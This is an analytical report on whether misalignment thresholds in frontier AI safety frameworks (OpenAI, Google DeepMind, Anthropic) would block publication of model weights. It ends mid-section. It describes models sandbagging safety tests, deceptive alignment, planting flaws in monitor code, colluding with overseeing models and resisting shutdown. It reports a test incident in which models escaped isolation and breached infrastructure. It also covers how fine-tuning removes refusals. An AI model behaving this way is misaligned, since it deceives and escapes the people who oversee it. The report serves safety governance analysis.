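# Whether autonomy, sandbagging and deceptive-alignment thresholds in AI safety frameworks decide if model weights are published

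## Background: ways of releasing a model, safety frameworks and misalignment categories

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, policies that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. Most are abilities a person could abuse, such as skill at planning a cyberattack. A few concern the model itself going wrong, by acting on its own for long stretches, hiding what it can do during tests, or working against the people who are supposed to control it. The question is whether a finding of this second kind would ever stop a developer from publishing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own machines.

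The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic contain few clauses that tie findings of autonomy, sandbagging or deceptive alignment to the publication of weights. They come closest to blocking publication indirectly, by requiring developers to secure weights against theft, which they cannot do while offering the weights for download.

### Weights and ways of releasing them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights, at great expense, and almost everything the model has learned is stored in them, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

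The narrowest way to use a model is inside the company that developed it. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), internal deployment means that employees use the model for practical work after a safety review has let it out of the sealed research stage. A developer can also give access to selected outsiders. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, a small number of trusted testers may sometimes try a model before the company has run its full assessment. Public access is wider still. Customers send requests through a website or programming interface, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. These are all forms of closed release. In an open-weight release, the developer makes the weights available for download.

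The step from public access to publishing the weights is much larger than the others, but the frameworks' terms make it easy to miss. OpenAI's three stages are research, internal deployment and external deployment, with no further stage for a model whose weights have been published.

Publishing weights is irreversible because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies, pause their use, or even find out where they all are. If a developer learns something alarming about a closed model, it can act the same day. For example, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads individually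 to decide which could safely resume.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, costs far less than the original training and can weaken or remove a model's refusals. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason to protect weights, warning that their release "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". Filters that screen requests on the developer's servers are not included in the download. People want open weights in large part because the same freedom lets them study a model closely and adapt it to their own work.

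Outsiders can also add abilities by retraining the model or connecting it to better tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. The company can measure a closed model again later and tighten its safeguards, but once it has published a model's weights, it has few safeguards left to tighten, even if later measurements find new abilities.

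### The form of a safety framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the safety policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI credits it with first proposing such policies. The policies differ in length and firmness, but most include a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision.

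Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying a foreseeable path by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determining the smallest set of abilities the model would need to follow it. It calls this set a Critical Capability Level. Since April 2026 the company has also used Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

The developer tests a model with "early warning evaluations". It tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computing time, so that a low score does not merely reflect a poor set-up. It also sets an alert threshold, intended to trigger if the model might reach the Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a response plan, usually built around safeguards. Security mitigations protect the weights from theft or tampering, while deployment mitigations, such as safety training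 and monitoring, limit what the running model does.

A governance body inside the company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, the body also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is low enough.

A threshold is usually a condition on release and seldom a ban. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, so it can still deploy a model with good enough safeguards. For example, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. It imposed its strictest security on work with the model and kept many workloads paused until they met the new standard. By September 1, when it published *Path to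 Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also meets that threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Much of that protection depends on OpenAI running the model itself, so it is unclear what "sufficiently minimized" could mean for published weights.

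Applying safety frameworks takes a good deal of judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

Anthropic's framework fits the basic form less well than it used to. Since February 2026, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

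### Misuse and misalignment

Google DeepMind defines misuse as the risk that threat actors use the critical capabilities of a deployed or stolen model to cause harm. For example, a criminal might get a chatbot to write malware. Misalignment is a gap between a model's own behavior and what its developers or users intend. Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) discusses misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

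The Hugging Face break-in is a real but messy example of misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking internal cybersecurity tests, with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, but people had given them hacking problems and loosened the usual restraints, so the models did not turn on their makers unprompted.

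Publishing a model's weights affects misuse and misalignment risks differently. Someone who wants to misuse a model benefits directly from being able to download it. Misalignment is most dangerous where a model has both access and trust, and Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to apply mostly to systems used heavily inside major AI companies. A model there could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence people use to judge its safety. Publishing the weights does not obviously increase that risk, but it does give the model many new operators, who each decide how much to monitor it.

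### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. A model might be able to hide a flaw in a program so well that expert reviewers miss it, but never do so unless asked. Anthropic says a developer might offer both kinds of evidence against the risk of sabotage: assessments showing that a model lacks the ability to carry it out unnoticed, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive or manipulate. OpenAI makes a similar division in its reports on new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on alignment and on how well monitors can detect bad behaviour, separate from its chapter on the Preparedness Framework's capabilities.

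One clear success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have brought out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models (Anthropic, 2026).

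A model's propensity to do harm is harder to establish than its ability to do so. Good behaviour in tests does not show what the model will do in a situation nobody tested, or in one it does not recognise as a test. The evidence may also stop applying once the weights are public, because anyone can retrain a copy to change its tendencies while leaving its abilities intact. A developer that approves a model able to do harm because it is not inclined to is therefore relying on a tendency that the developer cannot control after publication.

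### Autonomy, sandbagging and deceptive alignment

Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long task without human direction. For example, an engineer might ask a model for a new billing system on Friday evening and find it built, tested and running on Monday. Customers pay for this ability, but the worry is that it would also help a model pursue a goal nobody gave it. OpenAI's examples for the highest of its three loss-of-control tiers include a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people are actively trying to stop it.

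OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes sandbagging as "intentionally underperforming". For example, a model with extensive knowledge of chemistry might recognize that a set of questions comes from a safety test and get several wrong so that its score stays under the threshold. It might do this because someone told it to, or because of something it learned in training.

To sandbag safety tests unprompted, a model presumably has to recognise them, and there is some evidence that models are getting better at this. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning awareness that it is being tested, than GPT-6 Astra did. thezvi wonders whether sandbagging caused a slight fall in the newer models' scores on some biological tests, but says this worry comes more from general unease than from the scores. Evidence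 that a model recognises tests does not show that it fails them on purpose, and a slight fall in scores has many possible causes.

Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For example, an AI agent that helps to train the next model might follow every instruction while staff review its logs, then tamper with the training data on a night when the logging fails. Google DeepMind once gave this risk its own category. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policies, summarises that version's thresholds as covering misuse and deceptive alignment. The deceptive alignment levels were based on instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about how to reach a goal. Flynn and colleagues describe them as warning levels for when a model "starts to think deceptively".

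Autonomy, sandbagging and deceptive alignment need not hurt anyone by themselves. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores poorly on a test, can lead to harm later if the developer releases a model it would otherwise have held back. A deceptively aligned model may behave perfectly until it has an opportunity to misbehave, and its good behaviour is wrongly counted as evidence of safety. Autonomy mostly increases how much a model can do before a person steps in. There is a reasonable case for treating all three as warning signs, because by the time harm is visible, it may be too late to undo.

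The drawback is that developers are likely to respond less strongly to a warning sign than to a harm. They can do more research or monitor the model more closely without ever considering whether to publish the weights.

### The documents and their dates

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 15, 2025. On May 28, 2026, the company added the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on April 17, 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026.

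A check on December 5, 2026 found no successor to any of the four, but OpenAI is working on one. On August 18, it wrote that it needed an approach that goes beyond the current Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the existing text dates from December 2023. In late September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, has the same three Tracked Categories as version 2 of the Preparedness Framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These are the areas in which OpenAI sets thresholds that require safeguards. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, lists only formatting changes to the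 Frontier Governance Framework on September 10 (*OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026).

The evidence on the other two developers is older. At the end of July 2026, the web page for Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* still showed version 3.1. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February and July 2026, so version 3.4 may soon be replaced.

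## How a threshold can affect the choice to publish weights, and which safeguards survive publication

A safety framework can affect an open-weight release without containing any rule about open weights. It may require the developer to test the model again before publishing it. If the model has reached a threshold, the framework may also require safeguards on its use or protection of its weights against theft, and publication can make both impossible. Exception clauses, by contrast, let a developer go ahead with a release because the added risk is small or the expected benefit is large.

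### A new assessment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists releasing weights as a change that can require reassessing an existing model. If OpenAI wants to publish the weights of a model it already sells access to, staff must test the model again when the old reports on its capabilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply. The tests should match the access outsiders will have, so for published weights, staff should fine-tune the model before measuring what it can do. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study.

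Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out an approach for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They argue that a developer can judge a closed model as it will run, with refusals and monitoring in place, but should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning. The same model could therefore fall below a threshold if it is kept closed but exceed it if its weights are published. The difference is probably smaller at OpenAI, which already tests versions of its closed models that almost never refuse.

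A new assessment may never take place, and it would produce only a finding. OpenAI's rule applies when a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and a smaller model distilled from one that stayed below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a model when their capabilities have materially grown, so making an unchanged model downloadable would not clearly trigger a reassessment. Tse and colleagues want developers to treat a change in how a model is released as a reason to test it again.

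Few developers seem to test tampered copies of their models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contained no results from such tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

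### Safeguards on deployment

OpenAI must minimize the risks of a model that reaches its High threshold before deploying it. To do this, its staff list the plausible ways the model could lead to severe harm and match each with safeguards. If the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards too weak, it can recommend different deployment conditions. A threshold might well block an open-weight release this way, with the group advising OpenAI to keep the model on its own servers.

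OpenAI lists three kinds of protection against people who want to misuse a model: the model resists giving harmful help, monitoring catches people who get it anyway, and only trustworthy people have access. Monitoring requires the model to run on the developer's server. Selecting users stops working once anyone can download the weights, although OpenAI mentions that it might release weights to only some users. After full publication, only the model's own resistance remains, and it comes largely from training that other people can undo. Tse and colleagues likewise describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release.

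A developer can delay the loss of safeguards by widening access in steps. Z.AI did this with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, other users then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The earlier steps give a developer evidence while it can still decide not to publish, but publishing the weights removes the same safeguards whenever it happens.

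A framework's wording can also leave it unclear which safeguards publication requires. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's guidelines call for misuse safeguards on external deployment and misalignment safeguards on large-scale internal deployment. Someone at OpenAI could argue that publishing the weights, which is external, does not require misalignment safeguards. The framework's general duty to minimize severe risk weighs against that argument, because it covers harm that a misaligned model causes by itself.

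### Protection of the weights against theft

OpenAI also requires security controls for a High model, including strictly limited access, strong multi-factor authentication and round-the-clock monitoring. These controls would not protect weights that anyone can download.

This requirement matters most for AI self-improvement, the Tracked Category most concerned with human control of AI. Security controls are the only safeguard that OpenAI's guidelines specify for that category at the High threshold, so if anything in the guidelines blocks publication of a model at that level, it is the requirement to secure the weights.

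However, security rules are meant to stop people from taking weights without permission. A developer could argue that these rules apply only until it decides to publish the weights. OpenAI's wording leaves room for this argument because it calls for security controls during development and other safeguards before deployment.

The reasons for the rules make the argument look weaker. Google DeepMind worries that a thief could run a highly capable model without adequate control and oversight. Anyone who legally downloads published weights could do the same. If the danger comes from strangers having the weights, how they got them makes little difference.

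### Exceptions for marginal risk or expected benefit

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

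This exception is hard to use for open weights because OpenAI must stay more protective than the competitor. If the competitor has kept its model on servers, publishing OpenAI's weights would almost certainly be less protective. If the competitor has published its weights too, OpenAI would need a safeguard that survives publication and that the competitor lacks. The clause also requires an actual release, so a forecast that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model is not enough.

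In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from models already available, including other companies' models, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The exception's conditions don't apply to these reviews. Google DeepMind's exception is broader still because it lets the company weigh the benefits of open release against the risks.

Comparisons of this kind can go wrong over time because, as Tse and colleagues warn, small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each release looks acceptable by itself. Two developers could each justify a new model by pointing to the other's last one, and after several rounds both would have published a model that neither would have released at the start.

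### OpenAI's five claims about a misaligned model

If no exception applies, OpenAI may have to show that a published model will not cause severe harm on its own. Its framework gives five examples of claims the company could make, and one or more of them must cover each plausible path to severe harm. The table shows what happens to each claim when strangers can run and retrain the model.

| Claim | What it means | After publication |
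|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself | Holds only if it survives other people's fine-tuning and tools |
| Value alignment | The model avoids harm in new situations, even without instructions | Present at first, but retraining can remove it |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions, and the instructions rule out severe harm | Retraining can remove it, and strangers write the instructions |
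| Reliable system oversight | People and monitoring systems detect and stop harmful actions | Depends on whoever runs the model |
| System architecture | Restricted permissions and connections prevent harmful actions | Depends on whoever runs the model |

Oversight and architecture are part of the system that runs a model, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights. OpenAI's examples include limiting internet access, having people approve the model's actions and keeping logs that nobody can edit. A careful user can rebuild all of these, but a careless one might give the model an email account, a credit card and no supervision without the developer ever knowing.

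Good oversight is also expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The system pages the company's safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts, and they should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Few people who download a model will do anything similar. A developer can publish monitoring tools alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable them. Tse and colleagues still think the tools are worth including because they help prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

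OpenAI relies heavily on controls of this kind for its own models. In August it named monitoring, alignment and limits on what models can access as its three main safeguards. Its November account of its practices begins with sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, and adds alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment. Alignment is the only one of these protections that someone who downloads a model's weights also receives.

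Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely than closed release does, and they leave it out of their list of risks. This lack of evidence is a fair reason not to assume the worst, but it is weak reassurance because nobody can systematically monitor downloaded copies. Open weights also allow a different kind of oversight, since outside researchers can study the model's internal workings and might find a problem that the developer missed.

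Instruction alignment works as a safeguard only if the model's instructions rule out severe harm. OpenAI can write such instructions for a model on its own servers, but once the weights are published, any user can replace those instructions. The safeguard can then fail even if the weights are unchanged, because the safety of a perfectly obedient model would depend on who instructs it.

The claim that a model lacks autonomous capability is the one best suited to publication, because nobody needs to monitor a model for something it cannot do. But developers are becoming unable to make this claim about the strongest models. OpenAI reports that Astra, when equipped with suitable tools, can discover new vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks, even against many systems with strong defences, and that it needs no step-by-step human direction to do so. For a less capable model, the claim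 has to account for improvements other people could make after publication. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a little fine-tuning or extra reasoning can raise a model's performance significantly above its advertised level, and they say researchers poorly understand this hidden capacity in open-weight models.

A downloaded copy starts with whatever value alignment the developer managed to train into it, so the claim depends on how well that alignment lasts.

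### How well trained behaviour lasts

The best recent measurements concern refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), running 40 trials with different settings for each combination. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted a result only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%, since a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason well is not much of a threat.

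All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Hossain and colleagues ran fewer tests on larger models, but size did not seem to help. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83 under the same type of tampering. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so users can weaken a model's safeguards without intending to.

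Training designed to resist tampering mostly failed. A method called TAR, which simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst-case score of one Llama model by 0.12. But even before tampering, the TAR-trained model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

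Hossain and colleagues also applied each of seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They then tuned two of the defences against a weakened attack. One cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, so such training may stop a weak attack. Against the full-strength attack, every model scored at least 0.82 with either defence.

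Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between what the inventors of defences report and what other researchers find. The inventors often report that their defences resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

These experiments did not test whether fine-tuning can make an honest model deceptive. The results may still apply to value alignment, because refusals and honesty both come from training, so further training can probably change either. But many people want a model that refuses nothing, while few would benefit from one that deceives its own operator. Accidental damage is therefore probably a greater danger to value alignment than deliberate damage, so the results from harmless fine-tuning are the most relevant, though they also measure only refusals.

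Leaving material out of the original training data works better for some dangers than adding safeguards after training. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the dangerous capabilities through fine-tuning than methods applied after training did. But results depend on how developers filter the data, and one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

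Filtering training data is unlikely to work as well against misalignment. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can durably limit a model's knowledge of whole scientific fields, but cannot durably control simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. Deception looks more like a tendency than a field of knowledge. Autonomy draws on planning, coding and tool use, which customers want, so developers have no obvious set of documents to leave out.

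Users can also supply what a model lacks. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a suitable text. Tse and colleagues mention early work on training selected abilities into separate modules, which a developer could withhold at release. This method would be well suited to supporting a claim that a published model lacks autonomous capability, but researchers have shown it only at small scale.

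### Rules that forbid publication without mentioning it

A rule that requires a developer to monitor how people use a model, or to keep control of the model's permissions, forbids publishing the weights, even if nobody had open weights in mind when writing it. A duty to guard the weights also forbids publication, unless it applies only until the developer chooses to release them.

A requirement for good alignment is less clear-cut. Publication doesn't change how the original copy behaves, so a developer could meet the requirement by testing only that copy. If the developer must also show that retrained copies will behave well, the evidence on refusals suggests that this will be difficult.

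OpenAI has some choice among the claims on its list, because a single claim may be enough for each path to harm. It could give up the claims about oversight and architecture and justify publication by arguing that the model lacks autonomous capability. That may be quite reasonable for a weak model. For a model that can already cause severe harm by itself, OpenAI would have only the two alignment claims left.

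## OpenAI: autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories

OpenAI's earliest safety framework came closer to stopping an open-weight release over a model's autonomy than its current one does. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. Staff had to grade each risk as low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards.

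A model rated medium on the autonomy scale could carry out a series of actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server or completing a freelance job online. A model rated high could do open-ended machine-learning work on OpenAI's own production code. A model was rated critical if it could earn enough to keep itself running and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, get its own weights past OpenAI's security, or do AI research with no human help.

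This rule covered open weights because OpenAI defined deployment in a footnote as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact". Publishing weights is one of those ways, so the rule barred OpenAI from publishing a model that still scored high for autonomy with its safeguards on.

Safeguards would also have done less to lower the score of a published model. OpenAI's examples included refusals, restricting access to trusted users, and removing material from the training data. Only the last would still have much effect once anyone could download the weights. OpenAI intended to test the "worst known case" of the safeguarded model too. For open weights, that should include copies with the refusals trained away, which would probably score about the same as the model without safeguards.

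OpenAI also promised to harden its security against theft if a model scored high without safeguards. It said this might require running the model only in restricted environments, which would rule out letting the public download it. OpenAI called all of these levels speculative. It had no category for sandbagging, and it covered deception only as part of persuasion.

### What version 2 changed

In April 2025 OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement remained a Tracked Category, while Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without a binding threshold. OpenAI also added Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards to the Research Categories and removed persuasion from the framework.

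OpenAI also changed its rule for deployment. It dropped the low and medium levels, and with them the requirement to bring a model down to medium. It can now deploy a High model if the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. OpenAI explained that rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model was a flawed approach, and that it would assess each safeguard more thoroughly instead. This is probably better science, because a model that refuses a task in a test may still be able to do it. But staff now have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, whereas before they could compare a score with a fixed limit.

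OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
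- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it after the triggering event.

OpenAI can classify an area as a Research Category because nobody can yet measure it rigorously, or because it does no direct harm but could weaken safeguards against other dangers. OpenAI says the threat models for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication are not mature enough for tracking. It doesn't say which reason applies to sandbagging and undermining safeguards, though the second seems to fit both better. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable.

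The measurability criterion works poorly for sandbagging because the better a model is at hiding its abilities, the harder it is to measure how much it is hiding. The most worrying model is therefore the least likely to meet the criterion. In OpenAI's defence, a threshold that nobody can measure would either never trigger or trigger on guesswork, and staff who then had to hold back harmless models might stop taking it seriously. But OpenAI can ask for caution without a measured threshold. Nuclear and radiological risk, for example, is also only a Research Category, and OpenAI's potential response there is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

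### The four categories about misalignment

The table gives OpenAI's definitions and potential responses in simpler words.

| Research Category | What it covers | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level harm such as a cyberattack | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a safeguards report on misalignment |
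| Sandbagging | Performing so differently in tests than in real conditions that the tests are no longer valid | Use elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging, or a conservative upper estimate of the true result |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that add up to severe harm, without using capabilities from other Tracked Categories | Convert it to a Tracked Category |
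| Undermining Safeguards | Acting against the model's own safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it or planting flaws in safety code | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a safeguards case that holds up despite the behaviour |

None of the responses refers to publishing weights.

Long-range autonomy alone has no effect on a release. Suppose OpenAI trained a small model that could run an online shop unattended for a month but stayed below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI would not need a misalignment report, and the model's autonomy would not prevent OpenAI from publishing the weights. In practice, a model that capable might also reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI warns that a High cyber model with long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken its control over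 every other risk.

If staff do have to write the report, it might well lead OpenAI to withhold the weights. For a public download, they would have to explain what would stop a misaligned copy on a stranger's computer, and most of OpenAI's five claims about misaligned models would be hard to defend for such a copy. OpenAI also says that as this category matures it will decide how autonomy should affect deployment, including setting milestones for safeguards, but version 2 contains no such milestones.

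Undermining Safeguards depends on the same condition. If testers found that a High model was planting flaws in the code of its monitors, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards worked anyway, perhaps by adding another monitor that the model could not reach. The finding would matter no less for an open-weight release, even though published copies run without OpenAI's monitors and so have fewer safeguards to undermine. Each downloaded copy would keep the tendency to deceive, and many of the people running one would be easier to deceive than OpenAI's safety staff.

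OpenAI's response to sandbagging doesn't depend on a High or Critical finding. For example, if a model scores 30% on a test of dangerous biology and testers suspect sandbagging, they could fine-tune it to bring out its full ability, or assume that its real score is closer to 60%. If the higher score suggests that the model has reached High in biology, OpenAI has to apply the biology safeguards. Sandbagging could therefore lead OpenAI to withhold the weights, but the official reason would be the model's biological capability.

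OpenAI does not explain how to choose the conservative estimate, which is the hard part because testers who cannot get a model to do its best have little idea how much ability it is hiding. A very cautious estimate might put almost every capable model above the threshold, but a less cautious one might fail to account for the deception.

The category is also limited to a model's performance in evaluations. If a model quietly did careless work on safety research, Undermining Safeguards might fit better, because poor safety research can weaken future safeguards.

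Autonomous replication has the narrowest definition of the four. The model's illegal acts must together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model must also cause this harm without using the capabilities in the other Tracked Categories. A model that spread by hacking into servers would probably count as a cybersecurity risk instead.

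If OpenAI found this ability in a model, it would make the category a tracked one, and would have to agree on a threat model and thresholds after the model already had the ability. OpenAI does not say that a release must wait until this is done. Under the 2023 framework, a model that could survive and replicate in the wild was already classed as critical, and OpenAI could not have continued developing it unless safeguards lowered the score to high.

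Publication affects replication more directly than the other three. A closed model has to escape before it can spread, but people would make thousands of copies of a popular open-weight model. The model would only need to keep some of those copies running after their owners wanted to stop them.

OpenAI's strongest models already meet the condition for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. But OpenAI seems least likely to publish the weights of these models. It is more likely to publish those of weaker models, like gpt-oss, which may fall below every High threshold.

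### The clauses that mention weights

OpenAI mentions releasing weights only three times in version 2: in its rules on new reports, on fine-tuning during tests and on access for selected users. The fine-tuning is meant to show what people trying to misuse the model could do with it, and the rule on access appears in a table of safeguards against malicious users. OpenAI could use similar tests for misalignment, such as checking whether a little fine-tuning makes a model more deceptive or more likely to exceed its instructions, but version 2 does not require them.

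The strongest obstacle to publishing the weights is still the security that OpenAI requires for a High model. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generation of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI fears that progress at that speed could be too fast for it to oversee and control the system.

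In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had deployed externally at High in the self-improvement category, according to the assessment that thezvi quotes. OpenAI would therefore have to reconcile publishing the model's weights with a rule that strictly limits access to it. That rule already applied because of the model's biological and cyber capabilities, so the self-improvement finding changes little here. It would matter more for a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at biology and hacking.

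The exception for marginal risk covers only the Tracked Categories. If a competitor released an open-weight model that reached High in self-improvement, OpenAI could have grounds to relax its own safeguards in that area. If a competitor released a model known to sandbag, OpenAI could not use the exception, but it would have no required safeguards against sandbagging to relax. The 2023 framework had no comparable exception, so a competitor's release could not have justified a weaker rule.

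### Who decides

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision to release a model and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group cannot veto a release, and leadership can decide without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

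The group does make the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This could matter if OpenAI wanted to publish a model it had already tested for closed release and someone argued that the earlier reports were still sufficient. The group also receives the results of OpenAI's reviews of the Research Categories and can recommend changes to the company's practices. It could therefore advise against publishing a deceptive model even if the model had not crossed any threshold, but leadership could reject the advice.

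### The loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework puts autonomy and deception on one scale. OpenAI defines loss of control as the risk that arises when people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

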